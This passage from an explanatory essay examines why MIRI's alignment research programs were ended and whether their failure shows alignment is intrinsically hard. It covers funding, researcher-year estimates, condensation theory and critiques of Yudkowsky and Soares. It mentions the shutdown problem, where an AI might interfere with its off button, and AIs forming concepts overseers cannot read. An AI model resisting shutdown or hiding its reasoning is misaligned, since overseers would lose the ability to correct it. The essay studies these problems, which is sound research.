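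One reader asked what a pause in AI development would be for if nobody used the time to do this kind of research. The reader argued that even if smarter people were going to finish the research, MIRI should want to give them as much earlier work as possible. Another reader thought the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, which would mean that a long delay with no research achieves nothing.

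Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open to projects that would be valuable with a pause and to projects that would be valuable without one. But its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular to keep supporting it. Bensinger personally thought the world was better off with the research.

His reply suggests that time was only part of the reason. MIRI was now working to get governments to halt AI for decades, which might give slow theoretical research all the time it needed. To turn down the research even for that future, MIRI's leaders must have doubted the approach itself, or thought that smarter people would gain little from having it done in advance. Neither doubt appears in the newsletter's short explanation.

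There was also a case for separating regardless of the quality of the theory. An organisation that believed in the work could raise its own money and choose its own direction, which seemed healthier than staying at one whose leaders had lost hope in it. One outsider drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that the research should be ready for a period when AI could help to complete it, but decided not to publish it after talking to the team.

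### Demski's account

Abram Demski gave his account of the separation in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), which he wrote a little over a month after he lost his job. The discussions that led to the separation had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and looking for grants and jobs took up more. He had not found funding, so he invited readers to support his research with monthly donations.

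People inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue with roughly the same research. He planned to concentrate on the tiling problem, which he had come to see as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another that it cannot predict in detail. People face the same question when deciding whether to rely on an AI. His paper with Hsia and Rapoport followed in 2025.

Demski also had doubts about MIRI's secrecy. Soares had expected private research to be faster, but Demski thought it was significantly slower because researchers got less feedback. His years at MIRI had also left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He wrote that the idea had always been that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He still thought that some research should stay secret, mainly work on dangerous AI capabilities.

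This is one researcher's impression, though much of the evidence on the other side was also personal impressions. But MIRI's plan had a gap that did not depend on the mathematics. Its 2017 strategy called for sharing its insights with leading AI developers, yet one of its senior theorists could not say how a private success would have affected the world.

### Was the research a success?

MIRI's newsletter praised the team when it announced the separation. Duncan Sabien praised it more strongly during MIRI's fundraiser in December 2025. A reader deciding whether MIRI deserved donations had asked which of its projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what each project had cost. Sabien called the team a slam dunk in his reply, saying it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions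 of agency in AI.

Sabien added more generally that projects needed someone with a clear and ambitious vision, that smaller and clearer ones succeeded more often, and that MIRI's estimates of its chances had been fairly accurate. He admitted that this answer felt "sort of useless." He did not list the team's results or costs, so readers could check very little of what he said.

His judgement is compatible with the decision to end the program, since a team can do excellent research that is still likely to arrive too late. It is harder to reconcile with the views of some people who know the subject well. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened*, an early contributor calls Agent Foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" without much connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are now building. He is probably Slepnev, since he writes that the paper on cooperation between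 programs credits him with its main result.

Ngo himself is much more favourable, and considers Agent Foundations the only branch of alignment research that consistently aims at the kind of scientific progress he thinks the problem needs. He also cites a 2013 paper by Christiano and others on giving probabilities to statements about truth, which he says a professor of logic called a groundbreaking result that belonged in every logic textbook. But he concedes that researchers have not yet built on the decision theory or the cooperation result in ways that make their depth obvious. One commenter doubts that intelligence is simple enough for elegant theories. Ngo replies that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin.

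A proper post-mortem might settle some of this. After the 2024 newsletter, one reader wanted MIRI to examine its 2013 decision to focus on technical research. In 2025, the potential donor asked for a similar account of later projects. MIRI does not seem to have published one by October 2026. Its research page says only that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, went too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

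MIRI still does some alignment research, which it describes as "a fairly small part" of its activities, although a few outsiders have claimed that it stopped entirely. The alignment papers it lists first are from 2015 and 2016. The posts collected under *MIRI updates* in autumn 2026 include a new channel for AI news and a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance. MIRI has not announced any plan to revive its technical program, so there is no sign yet of the additional alignment research Bensinger expected it to sponsor.

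### A network instead of an institute

After the separation, supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) to try to give the researchers a new home. AFFINE applied for money on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little, so the researchers went on applying for grants separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists AFFINE among its recommendations for grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund also offered MIRI $1.6 million that year to match donations to MIRI's general fundraiser.

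AFFINE's clearest achievement so far is a month-long seminar near Prague in April and May 2026, which offered 30 free places with food and accommodation included. Many of the mentors had worked on problems that began at MIRI. They included Demski and his co-author Paul Rapoport; Ramana Kumar, whose work on self-trust had impressed the 2016 reviewers; Elliott Thornley, who studies shutdown; and Cole Wyeth, who studies how AIXI fails when it is part of its environment.

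The retrospective *AFFINE* argues that money and status go to research whose value is easy to see, and that most training programs want results within months. In a field without settled foundations, newcomers can meet such deadlines only by accepting somebody else's view of the problem and working on the easier parts. The organisers want to give newcomers time to question that view. This is a good reason to fund some slow research, but funders, like MIRI's donors before them, still need a way to tell slow research from research that is going nowhere.

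AFFINE is still small. *AFFINE event prep*, an appeal on the charitable funding website Manifund, lists a core team of Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer. Two years after the Agent Foundations team left MIRI, its supporters were still trying to fund a replacement for the institute. They were asking for money to prepare a second seminar and a fellowship, and hoped eventually to build a permanent hub that would support several research organisations.

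### Condensation

One of the most interesting recent results is a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, who had also worked on MIRI's theory. Demski explains Eisenstat's theory in *Condensation* (2025). People and AI systems both divide the world into concepts, but it is unclear whether different minds should divide it in the same way. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to natural latents* points out that the choice often seems arbitrary, because it depends on details such as the mind's prior beliefs and how it was built.

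Claude Shannon's information theory is about how short a complete record can be. The shortest record is usually unreadable, and a reader has to decode all of it to find one fact. Eisenstat instead looks for the arrangement of information that lets a reader answer particular questions while retrieving as little as possible.

Demski compares this to an information desk with a set of notebooks. Each notebook's label lists the questions it helps to answer. Guests may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must then fetch every notebook whose label lists any of them. The only goal is for the clerk to fetch as little text as possible.

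Suppose that a question about fluids requires 50 pages on differential equations and 30 pages on fluids. A question about animal populations requires the same 50 pages on equations and 20 pages on populations. The clerk could arrange the material in three ways:

| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete notebooks | 80 pages | 70 pages | 150 pages |
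| One notebook with everything | 100 pages | 100 pages | 100 pages |
| A separate notebook for the equations | 80 pages | 70 pages | 100 pages |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others whatever the guest asks, so the clerk doesn't need to know which questions are most common. This arrangement also makes differential equations a separate subject, because both answers use them.

In the mathematical version, random variables replace the notebooks, and entropy, a measure of average information, replaces the number of pages. For example, if the questions are about several tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the shared variable is the bias, and the other variables contain the remaining information about each toss. Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if the entropy it requires equals the theoretical minimum for the questions asked.

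His main theorem is that any two arrangements that come close enough to this ideal use approximately the same hidden variables. Two people who organise the same information well should therefore be able to translate between their concepts, even if they developed them separately. This is relevant to Soares's objection that an AI may begin to think in concepts its overseers cannot read. If the AI's concepts were close to the ideal for questions that people also care about, there would be some reason to expect a translation to exist.

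The theorem does not guarantee this for a real AI. Sometimes no arrangement is close to perfect. For example, two thermometers that usually agree share information, but the clerk must be able to work out the notebook's contents from either reading alone, so if every pair of readings is possible, no notebook can contain exactly the shared part. The theory also ignores how much thinking the clerk has to do, although any real mind has limited computing power. An AI that cares about different questions may also need different notebooks.

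In a follow-up, *Condensation and relevance*, Demski emphasises that condensed information lets people answer typical questions by looking at only a small part of it. This is close to what researchers in the 2017 program wanted from transparent cognition. Eisenstat has given well-organised thought one precise meaning, but developers would still need a way to make a powerful AI think like that.

Critics of Agent Foundations complain that its theories are rarely tested by experiment, although researchers can now easily test ideas on existing AI models. Defenders answer that Turing's theory of computation and Shannon's theory of information came mostly from thinking. Condensation might satisfy both sides, since researchers could test it by checking whether separately trained networks that answer the same questions have matching concepts.

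*Factored space models* (2024) cites Garrabrant's finite factored sets in a study of causation between levels of abstraction, such as the temperature of a gas and the movement of its molecules.

### Approaches that MIRI's leaders never backed

Other theoretical work on alignment has continued independently of MIRI's judgement. Wentworth, for example, has kept searching for natural abstractions, which are concepts that very different minds would share. Soares had doubted the central hypothesis of that work in 2022. Eisenstat's theory has similar goals and methods to Wentworth's. At least one former MIRI employee began working with Wentworth full time in 2026 while waiting to hear about a grant.

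Singular learning theory is further from MIRI's tradition. It uses geometry to study models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Roughly, it predicts that Bayesian learning may give more weight to a solution that fits the data slightly worse if many more nearby settings work almost as well. This may help explain what a network learns during training, whereas MIRI mostly studied ideal agents without assuming a particular training method.

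One defender of theoretical research accepted MIRI's pessimism about the work it had funded but remained hopeful about these two approaches and about agents with incomplete preferences. This person thought that, of the three, Yudkowsky and Soares had considered only natural abstractions, although Yudkowsky had also criticised incomplete preferences. Still, MIRI's leaders knew their own team's research far better than they knew singular learning theory, so their loss of hope in that research is weak evidence about singular learning theory.

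Some researchers have also reacted to slow progress by starting more research. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a group known for its work on singular learning theory, formed a nonprofit called Sequent because they believed that "alignment is not on track". MIRI's leaders had said much the same when they turned to policy, but Sequent plans to pursue a range of neglected technical ideas that might increase confidence in the safety of superintelligent AI.

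## Does a small team's failure show that alignment is intrinsically hard?

People can agree with Sequent's founders that alignment research is behind schedule but disagree about why. Alignment may be very hard, but MIRI's researchers may also have been too few, too isolated, or working on the wrong things. MIRI's failure is strong evidence that alignment is very hard only if the same team would probably have solved a moderately hard problem. Whether it would have depends partly on how much work the team did.

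### How much work MIRI did

MIRI does not seem to have published a total, but its reports give enough headcounts for a rough estimate. Soares and Fallenstein became full-time research fellows in April 2014, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) lists three fellows in the summer of 2015 (Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire), with Taylor joining in August and Andrew Critch in September. By October 2016 MIRI had seven technical researchers, according to Soares's *MIRI update and fundraising case* (2016). The later figures come from staff numbers MIRI gave while hiring for the 2017 program.

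| Year | Research staff | Estimated researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Yudkowsky only (assumed) | 1 |
| 2014 | three from the spring | 2.5 |
| 2015 | three in July, five in September | 3.5 |
| 2016 | seven in October | 6.5 |
| 2017 | about 11 in December | 9 |
| 2018 | about 14 in December | 12.5 |
| 2019 | 19 in December | 16.5 |
| 2020 | 20 in February | 20 |
| Total | | 71.5 |

The estimates assume that the team grew steadily between known headcounts. Starting in 2015, when Soares became executive director, they leave him out, as he left himself out of his own count.

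The true total could be anywhere from about 60 to 100 researcher-years. MIRI put a large share of its capacity in 2018 into growing the team. If recruiting and training took a fifth of the researchers' time from 2018 to 2020, the total falls to about 62. But the table leaves out interns and part-time associates, of whom MIRI had seven in October 2016, and everything the Agent Foundations team did after 2020. Counting the part-timers as two full-time researchers, and adding four people working on Agent Foundations until mid-2024, brings the total to about 102.

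MIRI's research staff did about 58 researcher-years of work from 2017 to 2020. Only part of that went to the 2017 program, because some of the staff, including Garrabrant, Demski and Hubinger, did their own research. If the program took between a third and three quarters of the staff's time, that was about 20 to 45 researcher-years.

These are small numbers for a scientific problem. Soares's toy model of alignment assumed 1,000 person-years. In an August 2019 interview with the forecasting project AI Impacts, published as *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano suggested that a thousand people working full time for 20 years might halve the risk of misalignment. MIRI did at most about 0.5 percent of that much work. It also divided its effort among many ideas, because it had a flat management structure and let its more mathematical researchers follow their own taste.

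### How far the failure should change anyone's mind

Suppose alignment is either so hard that a team like MIRI's was certain to fail, or moderately hard, so that the team had some chance of succeeding. The following numbers are illustrative.

Imagine 100 worlds, with alignment very hard in 50 of them and moderately hard in the other 50. The team fails in all 50 of the very hard worlds. If such a team would also fail at a moderately hard problem nine times in ten, it fails in 45 of the others. Someone who learns only that the team failed could be in any of those 95 worlds, and alignment is very hard in 50 of them, so the failure raises the probability that alignment is very hard only from 50 to 53 percent. If the team would fail at a moderately hard problem only half the time, it fails in 75 worlds in total, and the probability rises to 50/75, or 67 percent.

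In general, if p is the probability of "very hard" beforehand and q is the chance that a moderately hard problem would defeat the team, the probability after the failure is:

> p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

| Probability of "very hard" before | After the failure, if q is 90 percent | After the failure, if q is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 22 percent | 33 percent |
| 50 percent | 53 percent | 67 percent |
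| 80 percent | 82 percent | 89 percent |

In this example, people who disagreed before the failure will still disagree after it. For the failure to raise someone's confidence that alignment is intrinsically hard from 50 to 90 percent, the team would have to be able to solve a moderately hard problem about eight times in nine.

MIRI never claimed to be that good. *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), which announced its plan to hire engineers, warned donors that an experiment means "most things tried don't work". Sabien called the failed research push a speculative idea, and Dewey gave even a mature version of the older theory only about a 10 percent chance of being very helpful. If they were right about the odds, 53 percent is a more reasonable answer than 67.

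Counting Agent Foundations as a second failure adds less evidence than it seems to. If the two failures were independent, together they would raise the probability that alignment is intrinsically hard from 50 percent to 55 percent in the pessimistic case and 80 percent in the optimistic one. But the programs shared people, funding and ideas about what a solution should look like, so the same weakness could easily have caused both to fail.

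The calculation also uses only the fact that MIRI failed, not what its researchers learned. A clear description of the obstacle that stopped them could be much stronger evidence. Nobody outside MIRI has such a description for the 2017 program, but the open problems in Agent Foundations are public.

### Simplified problems that stayed open

Those open problems are the best evidence that alignment is hard. MIRI's researchers removed almost every practical difficulty they could think of and still could not solve many of the problems. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has a tiny world and unlimited time, and nobody has to train the agent in the shutdown problem. Developers of a real AGI will have limited computing power, a network they cannot interpret, and competitors. If theorists cannot say what the right behaviour is even with unlimited computing power, developers seem unlikely to find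 alignment easy under those conditions.

MIRI also missed its own target. In 2015 Soares set what he called a very ambitious goal of a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020", meaning a theory as complete as AIXI for an agent that is part of its world. In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter were still working out exactly how AIXI fails as an embedded agent, so the theory meant to replace it was evidently unfinished.

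The argument has weaknesses, though, because an idealised problem is not always easier than a real one. The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because it searches long enough to find a spurious proof. The shutdown problem requires an agent with no incentive to interfere with its button, while a developer might be content with one that almost never does. Christiano similarly told AI Impacts that he would not be especially alarmed to learn that no method can align an arbitrarily sophisticated AI, since people might still be able to "almost do it basically all the time".

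Some of the simplified problems also turned out to be easier than they looked. For example, MIRI's researchers arrived at logical induction within a few years. In 2017 the researcher Sam Eisenstat used ordinary Bayesian methods to solve one of the basic problems that had led his colleagues to look for other methods. In 2018 he solved a version of the tiling problem for agents that are uncertain about mathematics. MIRI described its public results that year as interesting but not groundbreaking. Still, the Bayesian result shows that MIRI's researchers could mistake a temporary obstacle for a fundamental one.

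### What Christiano infers from a short effort

Christiano thought this kind of mistake was common. He told AI Impacts that when someone "pokes" at a problem a few times without progress, he infers "not much" about how hard it is. In his experience, people often fail at first and then solve the problem after about ten years of effort. Several obstacles that he thought MIRI would once have defended as hard looked less solid after more thought.

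He also said that if someone makes up algorithmic problems at random, many will be impossible. Of the rest, many will take about a year to solve, and many others ten or a hundred years. He thought that if nobody can prove a cleanly stated problem impossible, it will rarely still look really hard after society has worked on it for ten years. His example of an exception was factoring large numbers, where people have found a long series of slightly better methods.

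Christiano said this 16 months before MIRI gave up on the 2017 program. MIRI had already been doing mathematics for six years, which is more than a few brief attempts, and by 2024 it had passed the ten years he mentioned. But he meant ten years of work by society, and MIRI still had only seven technical researchers in 2016.

Christiano's view fits the shutdown problem quite well. Soares and colleagues stated the problem cleanly, and Thornley's theorems rule out a solution under certain conditions. His view fits embedded agency less well, because much of the work there is finding a clean statement of the problem. Christiano thought messy problems were less likely to be impossible but more likely to need a great deal of work. So even if he is right about clean problems, MIRI's slow progress at deconfusion could be a sign that years of work remain.

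Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve alignment on paper in advance, with no further engineering needed, and said that MIRI's estimate was close to zero. If a team like MIRI's would miss an existing solution nine times in ten, then by the formula above, MIRI's failure should lower his estimate from one in three to 31 percent. If the team would miss it half the time, the estimate should fall to 20 percent. These figures probably overstate the change, because Christiano hoped to align systems that learn as existing ones do, while MIRI was looking for something to replace them. He also stressed that all his numbers were "very made up".

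### Other reasons a team might fail

MIRI did not always think it was too small, though its size is an obvious explanation for the failure. In 2016 it planned to stop growing at 13 to 17 technical researchers, a size it passed in 2019. By then it wanted more people because it had taken on software projects that engineers could help with. The team's membership also changed a lot as it grew. MIRI reported high turnover among research staff in 2017, and by 2020 almost half the team had been there for just over two years or less.

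MIRI's hiring was also unusual. In 2017 its two main requirements for engineers were programming ability and "value alignment", meaning that they shared its goals. By 2019 most of its recruits came from its own workshops. This is a sensible way to find committed people, but recruits found this way may be less likely to tell senior colleagues that their whole approach is wrong. There is little sign that the recruits lacked ability, and they included mathematicians with doctorates and former Google engineers.

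Outsiders found it hard to judge the team's quality. After Open Philanthropy's critical review in 2016, a commenter on *MIRI update and fundraising case* called several of its findings worrying. He bet $1,000 at even odds that the next review would be no more favourable, but he lost and the money went to MIRI.

Secrecy may have kept the team from finding its mistakes, as Demski came to suspect. But secrecy can't explain much of the trouble with Agent Foundations, because its open problems were public for years and outsiders didn't solve most of them either.

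MIRI may also have chosen the wrong problems. Christiano told AI Impacts that MIRI took responsibility for more than he did. If people build an aligned AI and it later builds a dangerous one, he considers that mostly the first AI's problem, because it will be smarter than its makers and know much more about the situation. He wanted only to leave future AI systems in about as good a position as people are in now. If he is right, MIRI spent years on self-trust and tiling when it could have left them to those systems. MIRI would answer that a mistake in the first AI's design could spread to all its successors.

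Around December 2018, Demski had what he called a big update against treating learning and decision-making as separate problems, and moved towards theories of learning like Kosoy's. This might mean that the earlier approach was wrong, or that five years of work had taught him something. Either way, MIRI did not spend ten years pursuing a single approach.

The explanations do predict different things:

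| Explanation | What people should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too few people | A much larger team makes steady progress on the same problems |
| Unusual hiring | A team of the same size, recruited differently, solves problems that MIRI could not |
| Secrecy | After MIRI publishes its old designs, outsiders find the mistakes and get them to work |
| Wrong problems | Developers align very capable systems without solving MIRI's problems |
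| Wrong kind of AI | Theories of trained networks succeed where theories of ideal agents did not |
| Real difficulty | Large, open teams using different methods get stuck at the same points |

Hardly any of this evidence exists yet. AFFINE is far too small to test the first explanation, and MIRI has not published the designs. The easiest test to run in 2026 is probably to give AI systems that can prove theorems the cleanly stated problems, such as the five requirements for shutdown. If thousands of attempts produce a solution, MIRI mostly lacked time and people. If they produce impossibility proofs under weaker and weaker assumptions, the problem really is hard, at least as stated. A lack of progress would be harder to interpret, because the AI systems might reproduce the habits of thought that held people back.

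### Was the theory about the wrong kind of AI?

Yudkowsky and Soares presented their case to the general public in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, called them "persistently unable to update their priors". Around 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about hand-coded AI systems, and for years he doubted that neural networks would achieve much, which he has since admitted was a mistake. Collier objects that deep learning changed how people build AI almost completely, yet nothing in the core of MIRI's argument changed.

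Collier expected the book to argue that superintelligence is dangerous however people build it. But the book spends a chapter on how developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, and gives this as a reason to expect the systems to have alien values. She points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would design AI by hand. She thinks the new methods might even help, because systems that learn from human writing pick up human values and ways of thinking.

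Another review, *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares have tried to adopt a broader picture of AI but still sound as if they are reasoning about a sudden jump in ability and about agents with utility functions. This matters here because utility functions were central to the shutdown results.

Both reviewers were criticising a book, not MIRI's research programs. But if they are right, the research may have failed partly because it was about agents unlike the ones people were going to build. Collier's history also suggests that Yudkowsky believed alignment was hard long before either program failed, so the failures cannot be his main reason for believing it.

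Sabien, speaking for himself again, replied that Yudkowsky's conclusion never depended on the choice between deep learning and older methods, and that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how someone would build AGI. On this view, any system powerful enough to end all wars or greatly extend human life would be very hard to make safe, because it is far easier to build one that doesn't care about people than one that does. Deep learning makes this worse, since developers no longer understand what they have built. Sabien compared Yudkowsky's wrong guesses about methods to wrong guesses about the next moves of the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can reliably predict its moves.

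Harms also answered Collier, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She had written that MIRI's argument depends on an AI rapidly improving itself, and that Yudkowsky and Soares consider work on present systems useless. Harms denied both. He thinks such work is relevant but insufficient, and that people get only one attempt at a superintelligence even if progress is gradual. He compares this to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Everything engineers have learned from earlier spacecraft will help, but they have only one chance. In the comments, Collier accepted that she had been careless about rapid self-improvement. She still thought the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it.

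Sabien's reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that powerful AI is dangerous, but it gives much less support to the inference that alignment is intrinsically hard because MIRI failed. He made an exception for the possibility that some particular architecture is what makes reliable alignment possible at all, and MIRI's research depended on that exception. Soares wrote in 2016 that the most important thing an additional alignment researcher could do was to help ensure that the first general AI systems were of an "alignable" kind, which he expected to be a small minority of possible designs. MIRI's failure to find such a design is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to align other kinds.

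Christiano also answered the small-target argument by pointing out that programs that can do your taxes are a tiny fraction of all possible programs, yet people manage to find them. He thought the argument could be made suggestive but deserved little confidence.

### Does anyone at MIRI make the inference?

MIRI's leaders have not claimed, in their public explanations of the two programs, that the failures prove alignment intrinsically hard. Soares left the cause open in 2020, and in 2022 he said he did not consider the problem extraordinarily difficult. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a post that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke, saying that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". If people have hardly tried, their failure is very little evidence of how hard the problem is.

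Harms came a little closer in his reply to Collier. He imagined Yudkowsky saying that people who tackle a problem that is too hard can spend a long time on it without getting near a solution, though Harms said he wasn't sure exactly what the real Yudkowsky would say. Predicting that hard problems cause failures is different from concluding that a failure means the problem was hard.

The closest thing to the strong inference is a second-hand account from Christiano. He told AI Impacts that he and some people at MIRI disagreed about adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make an AI misbehave and then train it on them. He thought researchers might be able to fix the method's known gaps, but the MIRI people thought it missed the real essence of the problem. He asked whether they had learned what that essence was from watching many plausible solutions fail, and by his account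 they answered "kind of like, yes".

Christiano objected that there had been hardly any candidate solutions that could have failed. He could think of "maybe one thing", or of arguments that showed only that some problem existed.
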